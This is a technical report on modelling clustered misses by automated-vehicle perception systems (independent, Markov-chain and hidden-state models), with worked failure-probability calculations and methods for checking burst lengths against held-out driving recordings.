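# Testing burst error models of perception against held-out data and closed-loop simulation

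## What burst error models are and what it means to validate them

The perception system of an automated vehicle turns camera, lidar or radar data into a list of objects, such as a car 40 metres ahead or a pedestrian near the kerb. Its mistakes tend to cluster. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same pedestrian in the next, because the cause of the failure (low sun, a parked van, a dark coat) is still present. A burst error model is a random model that reproduces this clustering. Engineers run such models inside a driving simulator in place of the sensors and the neural network, which takes less computation, or combine them with equations for the vehicle to compute the probability of a collision.

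Burst error models are a type of perception error model. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception error model as an approximation of everything between the world and the driving software. The model adds an error to the true scene to produce a perceived scene, which the driving software then acts on. Errors include wrong positions and wrong labels, but most work on bursts concerns misses, which are frames in which the system fails to report an object that is present.

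### Four models of one log

The raw material is a labelled log. For one object over twenty frames it might read as follows, with D for a detection and M for a miss:

D D D D M M M D M M D D D D D D M D D D

Such a log depends on its makers' earlier choices. Piazzoni and colleagues replayed the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, through the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and compared the output with the dataset's annotations. They allowed a match whenever a reported object lay within 10 metres of a true one, so a report nine metres off could count as a detection. The annotations come twice a second, so a burst lasting 0.3 seconds would appear in their log as a single miss or not at all. A burst length in frames therefore means little without the frame rate.

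The independent-error model has one parameter, the miss rate $m$. The log above has six misses in twenty frames, so $m = 0.3$. The model assumes that a miss in one frame doesn't affect the chance of a miss in any other, so the chance of $n$ misses in a row is $m^n$.

A state-dependent independent model lets the miss rate vary with something known, such as distance or occlusion. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use a synthetic detector of this kind that reports an obstacle 18% of the time at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 95% at 5 metres. For a real detector, they divide the distance into bins and estimate a detection rate in each. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) fits a separate model to each environment condition. Once the known quantities are fixed, though,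 a miss at one step in a model of this type doesn't change the probability of a miss at the next. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, take their one-step probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier reports each class for each true class, and multiply them to get the probability of a whole path.

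*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The paper explicitly assumes that its 11,108 test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A runtime check rejects doubtful images and takes another picture. About 17.9% of the test images failed this check, and the model treats each retry as a new draw, so the predicted probability of three rejections in a row is about 0.6%. But if glare spoiled the first picture, a second one taken a moment later will probably contain the same glare.

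Bursts in a raw log do not rule out a model of this type. If an object starts far away and comes closer, misses will cluster at the start even if each frame's outcome is drawn independently given the distance in that frame. Only the clustering that remains after accounting for distance, occlusion and similar factors is evidence of memory.

An observed Markov chain adds one frame of memory. It has two parameters: $p$, the chance that a detection gives way to a miss, and $r$, the chance that a miss gives way to a detection. In the log above, 3 of the 13 detections that have a successor lead to a miss, and 3 of the 6 misses lead to a detection, so $p \approx 0.23$ and $r = 0.5$. An independent-error model would put the chance of a miss at 0.3 in both cases. Communications engineers have long used this chain for lost packets. With the same notation, *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis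 of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) derives the long-run share of time in the failing state, which here is the miss rate:

$$m = \frac{p}{p+r}, \qquad \text{mean burst length} = \frac{1}{r}.$$

The parameter $p$ is easily mistaken for the miss rate. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a network emulator that used the configured "loss rate" as $p$, so with $p = 1\%$ and $r = 35\%$ the expected loss was 2.78%. Earlier versions of the set-up passed only $p$, which made the emulator produce independent losses, so the intended burst test contained no bursts beyond those expected by chance. A miss rate of $m$ and a mean burst length of $B$ require $r = 1/B$ and $p = mr/(1-m)$.

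Piazzoni and colleagues call the detection part of their model a hidden Markov model, but they also point out that its state, detected or not detected, is visible in the data. In this report's terms, it is a set of observed Markov chains, one for each combination of visibility level and zone around the vehicle. There are four visibility levels, and each zone is 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep.

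In a hidden-state model the state really is out of sight. The two-state version goes back to Edgar Gilbert and E. O. Elliott, who described noisy communication channels with it in the early 1960s. Perception is in a good or a bad state. It moves from good to bad with probability $p$ and from bad to good with probability $r$, and it misses an object with probability $g$ in the good state and $b$ in the bad one. *Delay-Sensitive Communication over Fading Channel* (2013) gives this as the original definition, with a separate error rate in each state. The overall miss rate is

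$$m = \frac{r\,g + p\,b}{p+r}.$$

Much of the literature uses a simplified version in which the bad state always produces an error and the good state never does ($g = 0$, $b = 1$). The errors themselves then form an ordinary Markov chain, as *Guessing Random Additive Noise Decoding of Network Coded Data* (2022) notes. In the general model, errors are independent when $g = b$ or $p + r = 1$.

A numerical example shows what the hidden state adds. With $p = 0.02$, $r = 0.2$, $g = 0.02$ and $b = 0.8$, the miss rate is 9.1%. After one miss, with nothing known about earlier frames, the chance of another is 52%. After two misses in a row it is 64%, because the second miss makes the bad state more likely. If a detection follows the first miss, the chance of a miss in the next frame is still 20%. An observed Markov chain fitted to the same data would give under 5%, because it ignores everything before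 the detection. The bad spells last five frames on average, but stray detections break them up, so the bursts average only 2.1 frames and do not directly show how long the bad spells last.

The extra parameters make the model harder to fit. When Gilbert tried to estimate the bad state's error rate from his own example sequence, the formulas gave a negative probability because the sequence was too short, so he assumed a rate of one half.

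### From an error model to a failure probability

To get a safety figure from any of these models, an engineer combines it with the controller and the vehicle's motion in a closed loop. Cleaveland and colleagues do this for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. They divide the car's distance and speed into a finite grid. For each cell and each perception output, detected or not, the braking controller and the equations of motion determine which cells can come next. The perception model supplies the probability of each output. Combined, these form one random model of car, controller and perception. A hidden-state model doubles the grid, because each cell then has a good and a bad version. A model checker, a program such as PRISM, then computes the probability of ever reaching a forbidden cell. For the aircraft of Păsăreanu and colleagues, this is the probability that the plane ever strays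 more than 8 metres from the centre line. Where several next cells are possible, or where the data fix a rate only to within an interval, the program returns a lower and an upper bound.

Closed-loop simulation matters because perception errors change the system's later inputs. If the system misses an obstacle, the vehicle does not brake, so the obstacle is closer in the next frame than it would have been, and the miss rate is different at that distance.

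This approach does not require errors to be independent, and it can be used to compute more than failure probability. In *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model perception as switching between modes according to a Markov chain, combine this with a linear model of the vehicle, and test whether the tracking error stays bounded in the mean-square sense. Their controller changes its gains with the mode, which assumes that the current mode is known. If the mode is truly hidden, the controller has no direct signal of when perception is failing.

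### Three meanings of "valid"

An engineer who calls a burst model valid may be making any of three claims. The first is an error match, meaning that the model's misses resemble the recorded ones in rate, run length and dependence on distance. The second is a behaviour match, meaning that the vehicle brakes, steers and stops in the same way whether its controller receives input from the model or the real perception system. The third is a conclusion match, meaning that the failure probability computed from the model agrees with the reference probability estimated from runs with the real perception system in the loop, or at least falls on the same side of the safety requirement's limit.

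In principle, a perfect error match would settle all three. If the model gave the right probability to every sequence of outputs for every sequence of true scenes, the controller would receive statistically identical input, so its behaviour and the failure probability would also match. No recording is long enough to establish a perfect match, so in practice people compare a few summary statistics. A model can reproduce those statistics and still give the wrong failure probability.

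Suppose the real system misses the obstacle in 10% of frames, in bursts that average five frames, and follows an observed Markov chain exactly. An engineer fits an independent-error model that matches the 10% miss rate perfectly but has no bursts beyond those that occur by chance. The car brakes fully at the first detection and keeps braking, so it collides only if perception misses the obstacle in every frame early enough for braking to prevent a collision. The requirement allows collisions in at most 1% of approaches.

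| Frames in which braking would still help | Real failure probability | Independent-error model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | Both violate the requirement |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.001% | The real system violates it, the model passes |
| 40 | 0.002% | practically zero | Both pass |

In the top row, the model gets both the number and the verdict right, because memory has no effect over a single frame. Its number is off by a factor of about 4,000 in the middle row, where its verdict is wrong, and by a vastly larger factor in the bottom row, where its verdict is right. Whether a crude model is good enough therefore depends on the controller and the requirement as well as on the errors.

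Checking run lengths would show that the independent-error model is wrong here, but a model can pass that check and still give the wrong failure probability. Suppose half of the log's frames show obstacles nearer than 40 metres, and all the misses fall in that half. The miss rate there is 20%, and the misses come in bursts that again average five frames. A single Markov chain fitted to the whole log reproduces the overall miss rate of 10% and the mean burst length. But for a five-frame window within 40 metres, it gives a failure probability of 4.1%, when the true figure is 8.2%.

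*The missing link* (2021), a safety engineering paper, observes that hazards arise from sequences of misperceptions, while the perception component works one frame at a time. For instance, repeated errors in locating an oncoming car can produce a wrong speed estimate and then a dangerous left turn. The paper's safety argument therefore includes an explicit expression that bounds the probability of the hazardous sequence in terms of frame-level error patterns. This expression may differ between driving conditions.

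In a more extreme case, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used the CARLA driving simulator to search for perception errors that score very highly on standard quality metrics yet make the planner break a driving rule. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* reports such errors for two different planners. One of the metrics even penalises the longest unbroken stretch of misses. Perception outputs with almost perfect scores can therefore still lead to a collision. Because the search was deliberate and the errors it found were isolated points in the space of planner inputs, the result gives little indication of how often such errors occur by chance.

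A conclusion match can also be deliberately one-sided. Cleaveland and colleagues call a system model conservative if the lowest safety probability it yields is no higher than the true one, so its computed failure probability is never too low. They achieve this by widening their detection rates, which makes the modeled errors somewhat less accurate but the conclusion safer. Conservatism alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that always returned a failure probability of 100% would also be conservative.

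Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to connect errors and conclusions formally. Their model is a set of possible systems, with an interval around each transition probability, and it is valid if the true distribution lies inside the set. They use new data to compute the probability that the model is valid. If it is, the safety bound also applies to the real system. But their formulation draws a new environment value at every time step. If real errors persist from frame to frame, the distribution of whole runs can lie outside the set even when each rate lies inside its interval.

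Piazzoni and colleagues define a perception error model as valid if and only if the vehicle behaves comparably with the model and with the actual sensing and perception system. This definition suits their purpose of injecting errors into a simulator to see how the driving software responds. They do not specify which quantities to compare or how close the match must be. Matching behaviour in ordinary runs also does not guarantee the right probability for a rare failure. For example, 500 runs without a collision are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability of up to 0.6%.

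They also concede that the criterion is hard to meet. A model tuned on simulated sensor data can be tested directly by running it and the real perception software in the simulator, on the same scenes and with the same vehicle dynamics. A model tuned on real recordings, like theirs, would need physical testing, which would also have to validate the simulator's vehicle dynamics. The alternative they mention is to check that the model's errors have the same magnitude and distribution as those of the system it replaces, which they describe as "more straightforward but arguably less effective". How much less effective depends partly on whether "distribution" includes timing, because the group found in an earlier paper, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), that the length of non-detection intervals strongly affected collisions. Recorded data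 allows only the weaker check, because the car's behavior in a recording is fixed and cannot change in response to the model's output.

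## When clustered errors change the computed failure probability

For a simple controller, such as the braking car of the previous section, an engineer can calculate by hand how far a wrong error model shifts the failure probability. The car's failure probability is the probability of $k$ misses in a row, and each error model has an exact formula for it.

### Formulas for consecutive misses

For independent errors with miss rate $m$, the probability is $m^k$, as before.

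An observed Markov chain has one more parameter, the probability $a$ that a miss is followed by another miss, which equals $1 - r$. The probability of $k$ misses in a row is $m\,a^{k-1}$, because the first miss has probability $m$ and each of the other $k-1$ has probability $a$. When $a = m$, misses don't depend on the previous frame and the formula reduces to $m^k$.

The hidden-state model takes more bookkeeping. The calculation carries two numbers from frame to frame: the probability that perception has missed every frame so far and is now in the good state, and the same probability for the bad state. A miss multiplies the first number by $g$ and the second by $b$. Between frames, some of the good-state probability moves to the bad state and some moves back. In matrix form,

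$$\Pr(k \text{ misses in a row}) = \pi D\,(PD)^{k-1}\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1-p & p \\ r & 1-r \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} g & 0 \\ 0 & b \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row vector $\pi$ gives the long-run share of time in each state, and multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds the two final numbers. Malak, Médard and Yeh (2018), in *ARQ with Cumulative Feedback to Compensate for Burst Errors*, use the same product $PD$ to analyse the retransmission of lost packets, along with a matrix for successes, $P(I-D)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Replacing $D$ with $I-D$ throughout the formula gives the probability of $k$ detections in a row.

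Starting from $\pi$ assumes that the $k$ frames begin at a moment unrelated to perception's recent history. That assumption may be wrong when a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van, because the van makes the bad state more likely.

### A worked example at ten frames a second

Suppose a detector runs at 10 frames a second and misses 5% of frames. The hidden-state model has $g = 0.01$, $b = 0.81$ and $r = 0.1$, so bad spells last ten frames, or one second, on average. Perception spends 5% of its time in the bad state if $p = 0.1 \times 0.05/0.95 \approx 0.00526$. The overall miss rate is then $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.81 = 0.05$.

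After one miss, the probability that perception is in the bad state is $0.0405/0.05 = 0.81$. By the next frame, this probability falls to 0.73, so the chance of a second miss is $0.73 \times 0.81 + 0.27 \times 0.01 = 0.594$. Setting $a$ to this value in the observed chain makes the two models agree on the miss rate, the chance that one miss follows another, and the mean burst length of $1/(1-0.594) \approx 2.5$ frames.

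| Misses in a row | Duration | Independent | Observed chain | Hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.0025 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.4 s | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.8 s | $3.9\times10^{-11}$ | 0.0013 | 0.0044 |
| 14 | 1.4 s | $6.1\times10^{-19}$ | $5.7\times10^{-5}$ | $6.7\times10^{-4}$ |

At eight frames, the independent-error model underestimates the failure probability by a factor of more than 30 million compared with either model that has memory. The two models with memory differ by a factor of 3.4, and the gap widens with every extra frame. In the observed chain, the chance of another miss stays at 0.594 however long the burst has lasted, but in the hidden-state model it rises to about 0.73 after the second miss. By 14 frames, the hidden-state model's failure probability is nearly 12 times the observed chain's.

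These figures apply to one particular block of frames, but in a longer encounter the dangerous burst could begin at any frame. *Distributions associated with general runs and patterns in hidden Markov models* (2007) gives a general method for computing the probability of such a burst. It adds a counter for the current run to the model's state, and an absorbing state that the model enters when the run reaches length $k$ and never leaves. The probability of being in the absorbing state after $t$ frames is the probability that the longest run so far is at least $k$.

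The average number of such bursts is easier to compute, and the probability of at least one burst can't exceed it. In 100 frames of the example, or ten seconds, the average for bursts of eight or more misses is $3.5\times10^{-9}$ with independent errors, 0.050 in the observed chain and 0.115 in the hidden-state model. The probability in the hidden-state model is somewhat below 0.115 because a single bad spell can produce two long bursts separated by a stray detection.

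### Why the direction of the error depends on the requirement

If the controller cannot tolerate even one missed frame in eight, the same three models, with the same parameters, rank in a different order by computed failure probability.

| Failure occurs if perception misses | Independent | Observed chain | Hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 8 frames | $3.9\times10^{-11}$ | 0.0013 | 0.0044 |
| at least 2 of the 8 | 0.057 | 0.103 | 0.070 |
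| at least 1 of the 8 | 0.337 | 0.183 | 0.153 |

In the bottom row, the independent-error model is the pessimistic one, with a failure probability more than twice that of the hidden-state model. All three models produce an average of 0.4 misses per eight-frame window. Clustering puts the same number of misses into fewer windows, so more windows contain none and more contain several. A window with at least one miss contains an average of 1.2 misses in the independent-error model and 2.6 in the hidden-state model.

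Reliability theory has a general version of this argument. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, study a form of positive dependence called association: any two quantities that rise, or at least never fall, as the variables rise have a covariance of zero or more. The misses in the two-state models are associated whenever $p + r < 1$ and $b > g$, as in the example. In their reliability lectures at the University of Oslo, Huseby and Dahl give two inequalities for associated lifetimes which, applied to misses, become

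$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ missed}) \ge m^k, \qquad \Pr(\text{none of } k \text{ missed}) \ge (1-m)^k.$$

The first inequality covers a controller that fails only after $k$ misses. It resembles a parallel system, which works as long as one component works, and assuming independence understates its risk. The second covers a controller that fails at the first miss, like a series system, which needs every component. Here, assuming independence overstates the risk. For other structures, Huseby and Dahl conclude that nobody can say in advance whether independence will overstate or understate the risk. In the middle row of the table, it understates the risk. The observed chain gives a higher failure probability than the hidden-state model in that row but a lower one when failure takes eight straight misses, so a model with more memory is not always more conservative.

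Measured radio links show the same reversal. In *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity*, Nielsen, Leyva-Mayorga and Popovski sent a small packet every 100 milliseconds over LTE and over Wi-Fi. They treated any packet later than 38.25 milliseconds as lost, a deadline chosen so that both links lost about 5% of packets. The fitted chains imply similar loss rates, 6.5% for LTE and 5.2% for Wi-Fi, but the probability that one loss follows another is 0.74 on LTE and only 0.053 on Wi-Fi. The Wi-Fi probability is almost the same as the link's overall loss rate, so its losses are close to independent.

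With the fitted values, the formulas above give a probability of eight straight losses of 0.008 for LTE and $6\times10^{-11}$ for Wi-Fi. The probability of at least one loss in eight packets is 0.18 for LTE and 0.35 for Wi-Fi. The authors therefore prefer LTE for a service that any single loss would interrupt and Wi-Fi for one that can tolerate short gaps. They collected the data at one university campus and caution that other sites may differ.

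A driving controller may need only an occasional detection for one task and several linked frames for another. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* tested Apollo's planner in simulation. In one scenario, the planner followed another car while a two-state Markov chain hid that car for intervals of varying length. The planner handled frequent short gaps better than rare long ones, as one would expect of a controller that needs only an occasional detection. In another scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame but lost track of them at random, and then treated the next detection as a new object. As the chance of a track loss approached one half, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict the crossing and did not brake. Frequent interruptions caused this failure because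 a speed estimate needs several linked frames. An engineer who replaced clustered errors with independent ones at the same rate could therefore underestimate the failure probability in the first scenario and overestimate it in the second.

### Burst length and the reaction margin

The size of the error depends on how long bursts last compared with the controller's reaction margin, meaning the longest gap in detection from which it can still recover. For an observed chain with mean burst length $B$ frames, $a = 1 - 1/B$ and the failure probability is

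$$m\left(1-\frac{1}{B}\right)^{k-1} \approx m\,e^{-(k-1)/B} \quad \text{when } B \text{ is large}.$$

With a 5% miss rate and a margin of eight frames, this gives a failure probability of 0.0004 for bursts averaging two frames, 0.010 for five and 0.035 for twenty. The probability cannot exceed 0.05, because the detector must miss the first frame of a block to miss the whole block. When bursts are much longer than the margin, the failure probability approaches the plain miss rate, and the other seven frames offer almost no protection.

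The margin also has to be in seconds. Doubling the frame rate to 20 a second turns a 0.8-second margin into 16 frames, and the independent-error model then gives a failure probability of $1.5\times10^{-21}$. Extra frames of the same glare can't make the car that much safer. The hidden-state model has a milder form of this problem. If the bad spells still last one second and the two miss rates stay the same, its failure probability falls from 0.0044 to 0.0008, because it still draws each frame's outcome independently within a bad spell.

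A real controller's margin is often shorter than its braking distance suggests. In highway simulations, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the car ahead disappear temporarily from perception. Disappearances longer than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Those collisions happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The experiment imposed these gaps, so it doesn't show how often a detector would produce them, but it does put that controller's margin at about four or five frames at ten frames a second.

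A tracker can increase the number of missed detections needed to cause a crash. The case study in *The missing link* concerns a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h with PointPillars, a lidar object detector, running at 10 frames a second. The tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, a collision becomes unavoidable after another 0.48 seconds without braking, or five more frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, in an approach of at most 55 frames. In ordinary scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. *The missing link* raises this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives a probability of $1.15\times10^{-5}$ for 14 or more misses in 55 frames.

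The worked example's models have a lower miss rate than the case study, 5%, but much higher tail probabilities. The observed chain gives $5.7\times10^{-5}$ for missing 14 specified frames in a row, five times the case study's figure for 14 misses anywhere among 55. The hidden-state model gives $6.7\times10^{-4}$, nearly 60 times the case study's figure. The example's parameters are invented, so these results don't establish that the published figure is wrong. They do show that it is an upper bound only if misses are independent, and that the allowance for sampling error in the miss rate doesn't account for misses persisting from frame to frame.

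The authors consider independence appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They expect rain to disturb each frame separately, whereas a car's reflective surface stays the same throughout the approach. If a tenth of the 5.2% miss rate came from cars that the detector never detects, about one stopped car in 190 would be missed for the entire approach, and the failure probability would be at least 0.005, about 450 times the published bound. To stay within the bound, fewer than one car in 87,000 could be of this kind.

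An engineer can also drop the independence assumption without assuming any other form of dependence between frames. By Markov's inequality, a detector with a 6.7% miss rate misses 14 or more of 55 frames with probability at most $55 \times 0.067/14 \approx 0.26$. The gap between 0.26 and $1.15\times10^{-5}$ comes entirely from assuming independence.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, adopt the same margin of nine misses plus five for a camera detector, but count every miss of a stopped car ahead as a crash. The calculation therefore needs only a per-frame miss rate, which was 23% on their data after they excluded two sets of conditions in which the detector was unreliable. Multiplying this by the rate at which the vehicle meets stopped cars gives $5.1\times10^{-4}$, compared with $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for the corresponding quantity in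 the earlier case study. The detectors and datasets differ, but most of the gap arises because the later calculation treats a single miss as a crash, although the system can survive the first 13. This assumption is cautious, but it leaves the tracker's benefit out of the calculation.

### False alerts in satellite navigation

Aviation engineers have analyzed the opposite case, in which a single event violates the requirement, so assuming independent errors overestimates the failure probability. A satellite-navigation receiver on an aircraft computes its position from all the satellites in view, and again with each satellite left out. If one of these partial solutions differs too much from the full one, the receiver raises an alert, because a satellite may be faulty. Measurement noise can also cause a false alert, which can interrupt a landing approach. For one class of approach, the probability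 of a false vertical alert must not exceed $4\times10^{-6}$ per 15 seconds. The designer must convert this to a limit for each one-second sample. If the noise is white (independent from one sample to the next), the limit is one fifteenth of the total, or $2.7\times10^{-7}$.

Real ranging errors change slowly, and models often give them a time constant of about 100 seconds. In *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, an undated paper whose newest reference is from 2013, Dunik and Orejas modeled each second's error as 0.99 times the previous one plus a small new random disturbance. They set the alert threshold so that a sample considered on its own would exceed it with probability $10^{-6}$. They then simulated many error histories, discarded each one as soon as it crossed the threshold, and recorded how often the remaining ones crossed it at the next step. By the hundredth sample,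 this conditional false-alert probability had fallen to about $0.16\times10^{-6}$, less than one-sixth of its value under white noise.

An error that has stayed within the threshold until now has usually been well inside it and cannot move far in a second, so it is unlikely to cross the threshold in that time. Similarly, in the worked example, the chance of a miss in the eighth frame under the hidden-state model is 1.5% after seven detections in a row, compared with an overall miss rate of 5%.

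Designers already had a shortcut for correlated noise, which was to count independent samples. A 15-second period is shorter than the time constant, so they treated the whole period as one sample and gave it the full allowance of $4\times10^{-6}$, fifteen times the white-noise limit. Dunik and Orejas found that the correct factor was about five, so the white-noise limit was too strict and the shortcut allowed roughly three times too much.

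The practical effect was modest. The receiver reports a protection level, an upper limit on its vertical position error, and a lower value makes the system look better. The largest value across 266,400 combinations of place and time was 19.62 metres with the white-noise limit, 18.85 with the shortcut and 19.17 with the corrected limit. For Gaussian noise, a small shift in the threshold greatly changes the tail probability, so a large error in the probability changes the protection level by only a few tens of centimetres. The effect would not be limited in this way for a braking controller whose margin is a fixed number of frames. The calculation also takes the noise model and its time constant as given, and the authors did not check the result against false alerts counted in service.

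When the same shortcut is applied to perception, no single effective number of frames works for both requirements. Dividing eight frames by a mean burst length of 2.5 frames gives about 3.2 "independent" frames. For the requirement that a single miss violates, this gives 0.153, which happens to equal the hidden-state model's figure and is below the observed chain's 0.183. For eight straight misses, it gives $6\times10^{-5}$, while the observed chain gives 0.0013 and the hidden-state model 0.0044.

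### Which parameters a real detector has

These formulas don't give the value of $a$ for a real detector or the length of its bad spells. The miss rate isn't enough to estimate $a$, since the two radio links lost packets at similar rates but their values of $a$ differed by a factor of 14. An error in $a$ also causes a larger relative error in the computed probability of a longer burst. In the observed chain, raising $a$ from 0.544 to 0.644 increases the probability of eight straight misses from 0.0007 to 0.0023.

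Models with the same $m$ and $a$ can still give very different probabilities of eight straight misses. Suppose the detector never sees 2.9% of cars and misses each of the others in 2.1% of frames, independently from frame to frame. This is a hidden-state model whose state never changes during an encounter. Across all cars, its miss rate is 5% and its value of $a$ is 0.594, the same as in the worked example, but its probability of eight straight misses is 0.029. That is nearly seven times the hidden-state figure in the table and 22 times the observed chain's. To tell the three models apart, an engineer needs recordings long enough to show how often long bursts occur and how the chance of a miss depends on several earlier frames.

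## Checking run lengths against held-out recordings

To check run lengths, an engineer measures how long misses last in held-out recordings and compares the result with the bursts the model generates. Per-frame accuracy can't replace this check. Mao, Yang and Dally point out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) that a detector that misses an object for the first half of its frames and finds it in the rest can have the same average precision, the standard accuracy score, as one that misses it in every other frame. The first detector's misses form one burst lasting half the track, while the second detector's bursts last one frame each.

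### From recordings to runs

The engineer first splits the recordings by drive. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split by frame would put parts of the same burst into both the fitting data and the test data, and break up the runs. Short scenes cut from one drive belong on the same side of the split. The detector must also not have trained on the held-out drives, because a network usually misses fewer objects in images it has trained on.

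The next step is to match the detector's reports to the labelled objects. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall pairing in each frame. They accept a pair only if the two centres lie within 2 metres. A labelled object without a partner counts as a miss.

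The engineer then puts each object's outcomes in time order and splits them into runs of detections and misses. The 20-frame log in the first section contains bursts of three, two and one frames, and runs of four, one, six and three detections. The first and last detection runs touch the ends of the log, so their true lengths are at least four and three frames.

Most missed objects don't matter to a braking controller. Kaul and colleagues computed the deceleration that each missed object would require. About 90% of the nuScenes cars that their method scored as requiring hard braking were outside the vehicle's path, with a median sideways offset above 20 metres. Pooling all objects would therefore test the burst model mainly on cars that the controller can ignore. The engineer should select objects by the same rule as the safety requirement.

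### Runs cut off by the end of a track

Statisticians call a run censored if the data show only part of it. Long bursts are more likely than short ones to reach the end of a track, so discarding censored bursts, or treating them as finished, makes bursts look shorter than they are. The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids this by using each burst only for as long as its outcome is known. The estimated share of bursts lasting more than $d$ frames is

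$$\hat S(d) = \prod_{j=1}^{d}\left(1-\frac{e_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of bursts that lasted at least $j$ frames and whose next outcome is on record, and $e_j$ is the number of those that ended after exactly $j$ frames.

Suppose that, of 100 bursts, 50 end after one frame, 20 end after two, 10 are censored after two frames because the track ends, and 20 last longer. Half of the bursts last beyond the first frame. Of the 40 with a known outcome after the second frame, half continue, so an estimated 25% of all bursts last more than two frames. Treating the ten censored bursts as finished would give 20%, and dropping them would give 22%.

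Standard software treats a censored time as "lasted longer than this". A burst cut off after $c$ misses may have ended at exactly $c$, so the engineer should enter it as $c-1$. Entering $c$ would be off by one frame, which matters when bursts average two or three frames.

Bursts already under way when the track begins are harder to handle. If burst lengths are geometric, the chance of another miss is the same after every miss, so the time already elapsed doesn't matter and these bursts can be included with the rest. The elapsed time does matter in a hidden-state model, so the engineer can leave these bursts out of the curve and compare them separately with bursts that the model produces at the start of simulated tracks. Objects missed in every frame produce bursts that are cut off at both ends, and these objects need a separate count so that the analysis doesn't omit them.

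The estimate also assumes that the cut-off does not depend on how long the burst would have lasted. If annotators stop labelling a pedestrian who is mostly hidden, tracks will tend to end during bursts, and the estimate will be too low.

### Survival curves on a log scale

A survival curve shows the share of bursts that last at least $d$ frames. For an observed Markov chain, this share is $a^{d-1}$, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, the Markov chain and the hidden-state model both have a mean burst length of 2.46 frames, but their curves differ.

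| Burst lasts at least | Observed chain | Hidden-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 frames | 59.4% | 40.0% |
| 4 frames | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 8 frames | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 14 frames | 0.11% | 0.89% |

The hidden-state curve drops steeply over the first frame and then flattens. About 46% of its bursts begin in the good state, and nearly all of these end after one frame. The rest begin in the bad state, where the chance of another miss is about 73%. The two curves cross at four frames, so comparing them at that length would show no difference. The last row matters most for the stopped-car scenario of Salvi and colleagues, where it takes 14 misses to cause a crash.

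Pooling near and far objects can flatten the curve even without a hidden state. To test for this, the engineer can run the state-dependent independent model along the held-out tracks, with their recorded distances and occlusions, and extract runs by the same rules. The recorded curve points to additional memory only if it stays above the simulated one at long lengths.

### How many bursts the comparison needs

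Suppose the hidden-state model is true and an engineer tests the observed chain by counting bursts of eight or more frames. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the engineer needs about 240 bursts in total for an 80% chance of rejecting the chain. At 0.0203 bursts per frame, that is roughly 12,000 frames, or 20 minutes with one object in view at ten frames a second. This calculation assumes that the chain's parameters are known from the fitting data and that the bursts are independent. In the hidden-state model, a bad spell contains about two bursts on average, so the engineer would actually need somewhat more data.

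Counting one-frame bursts requires far less data. They make up 60% of bursts in the hidden-state model and 41% in the chain, so about 50 bursts, or 2,500 frames, would be enough to reveal the difference. The models differ even more in their runs of detections. In the hidden-state model, 26% of these runs last a single frame, because stray detections interrupt bad spells, compared with 2% in the chain.

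These less demanding tests can reject the chain, but they provide little information about how often long bursts occur. Extra one-frame bursts could come from a flickering detector that has no lasting bad state.

### Why ordinary p-values fail

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest vertical gap between the observed and predicted curves and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model is right. The usual conversion assumes a continuous quantity and a distribution fixed in advance. Burst lengths are whole numbers, so the standard p-values are too large. Fitting the model to the bursts being tested also pulls the predicted curve towards the observed one, which shrinks the gap. *Goodness-of-fit testing based on a weighted bootstrap* (2012) explains that the right critical values usually depend on the distribution being tested, so a single corrected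 table wouldn't generally solve the problem.

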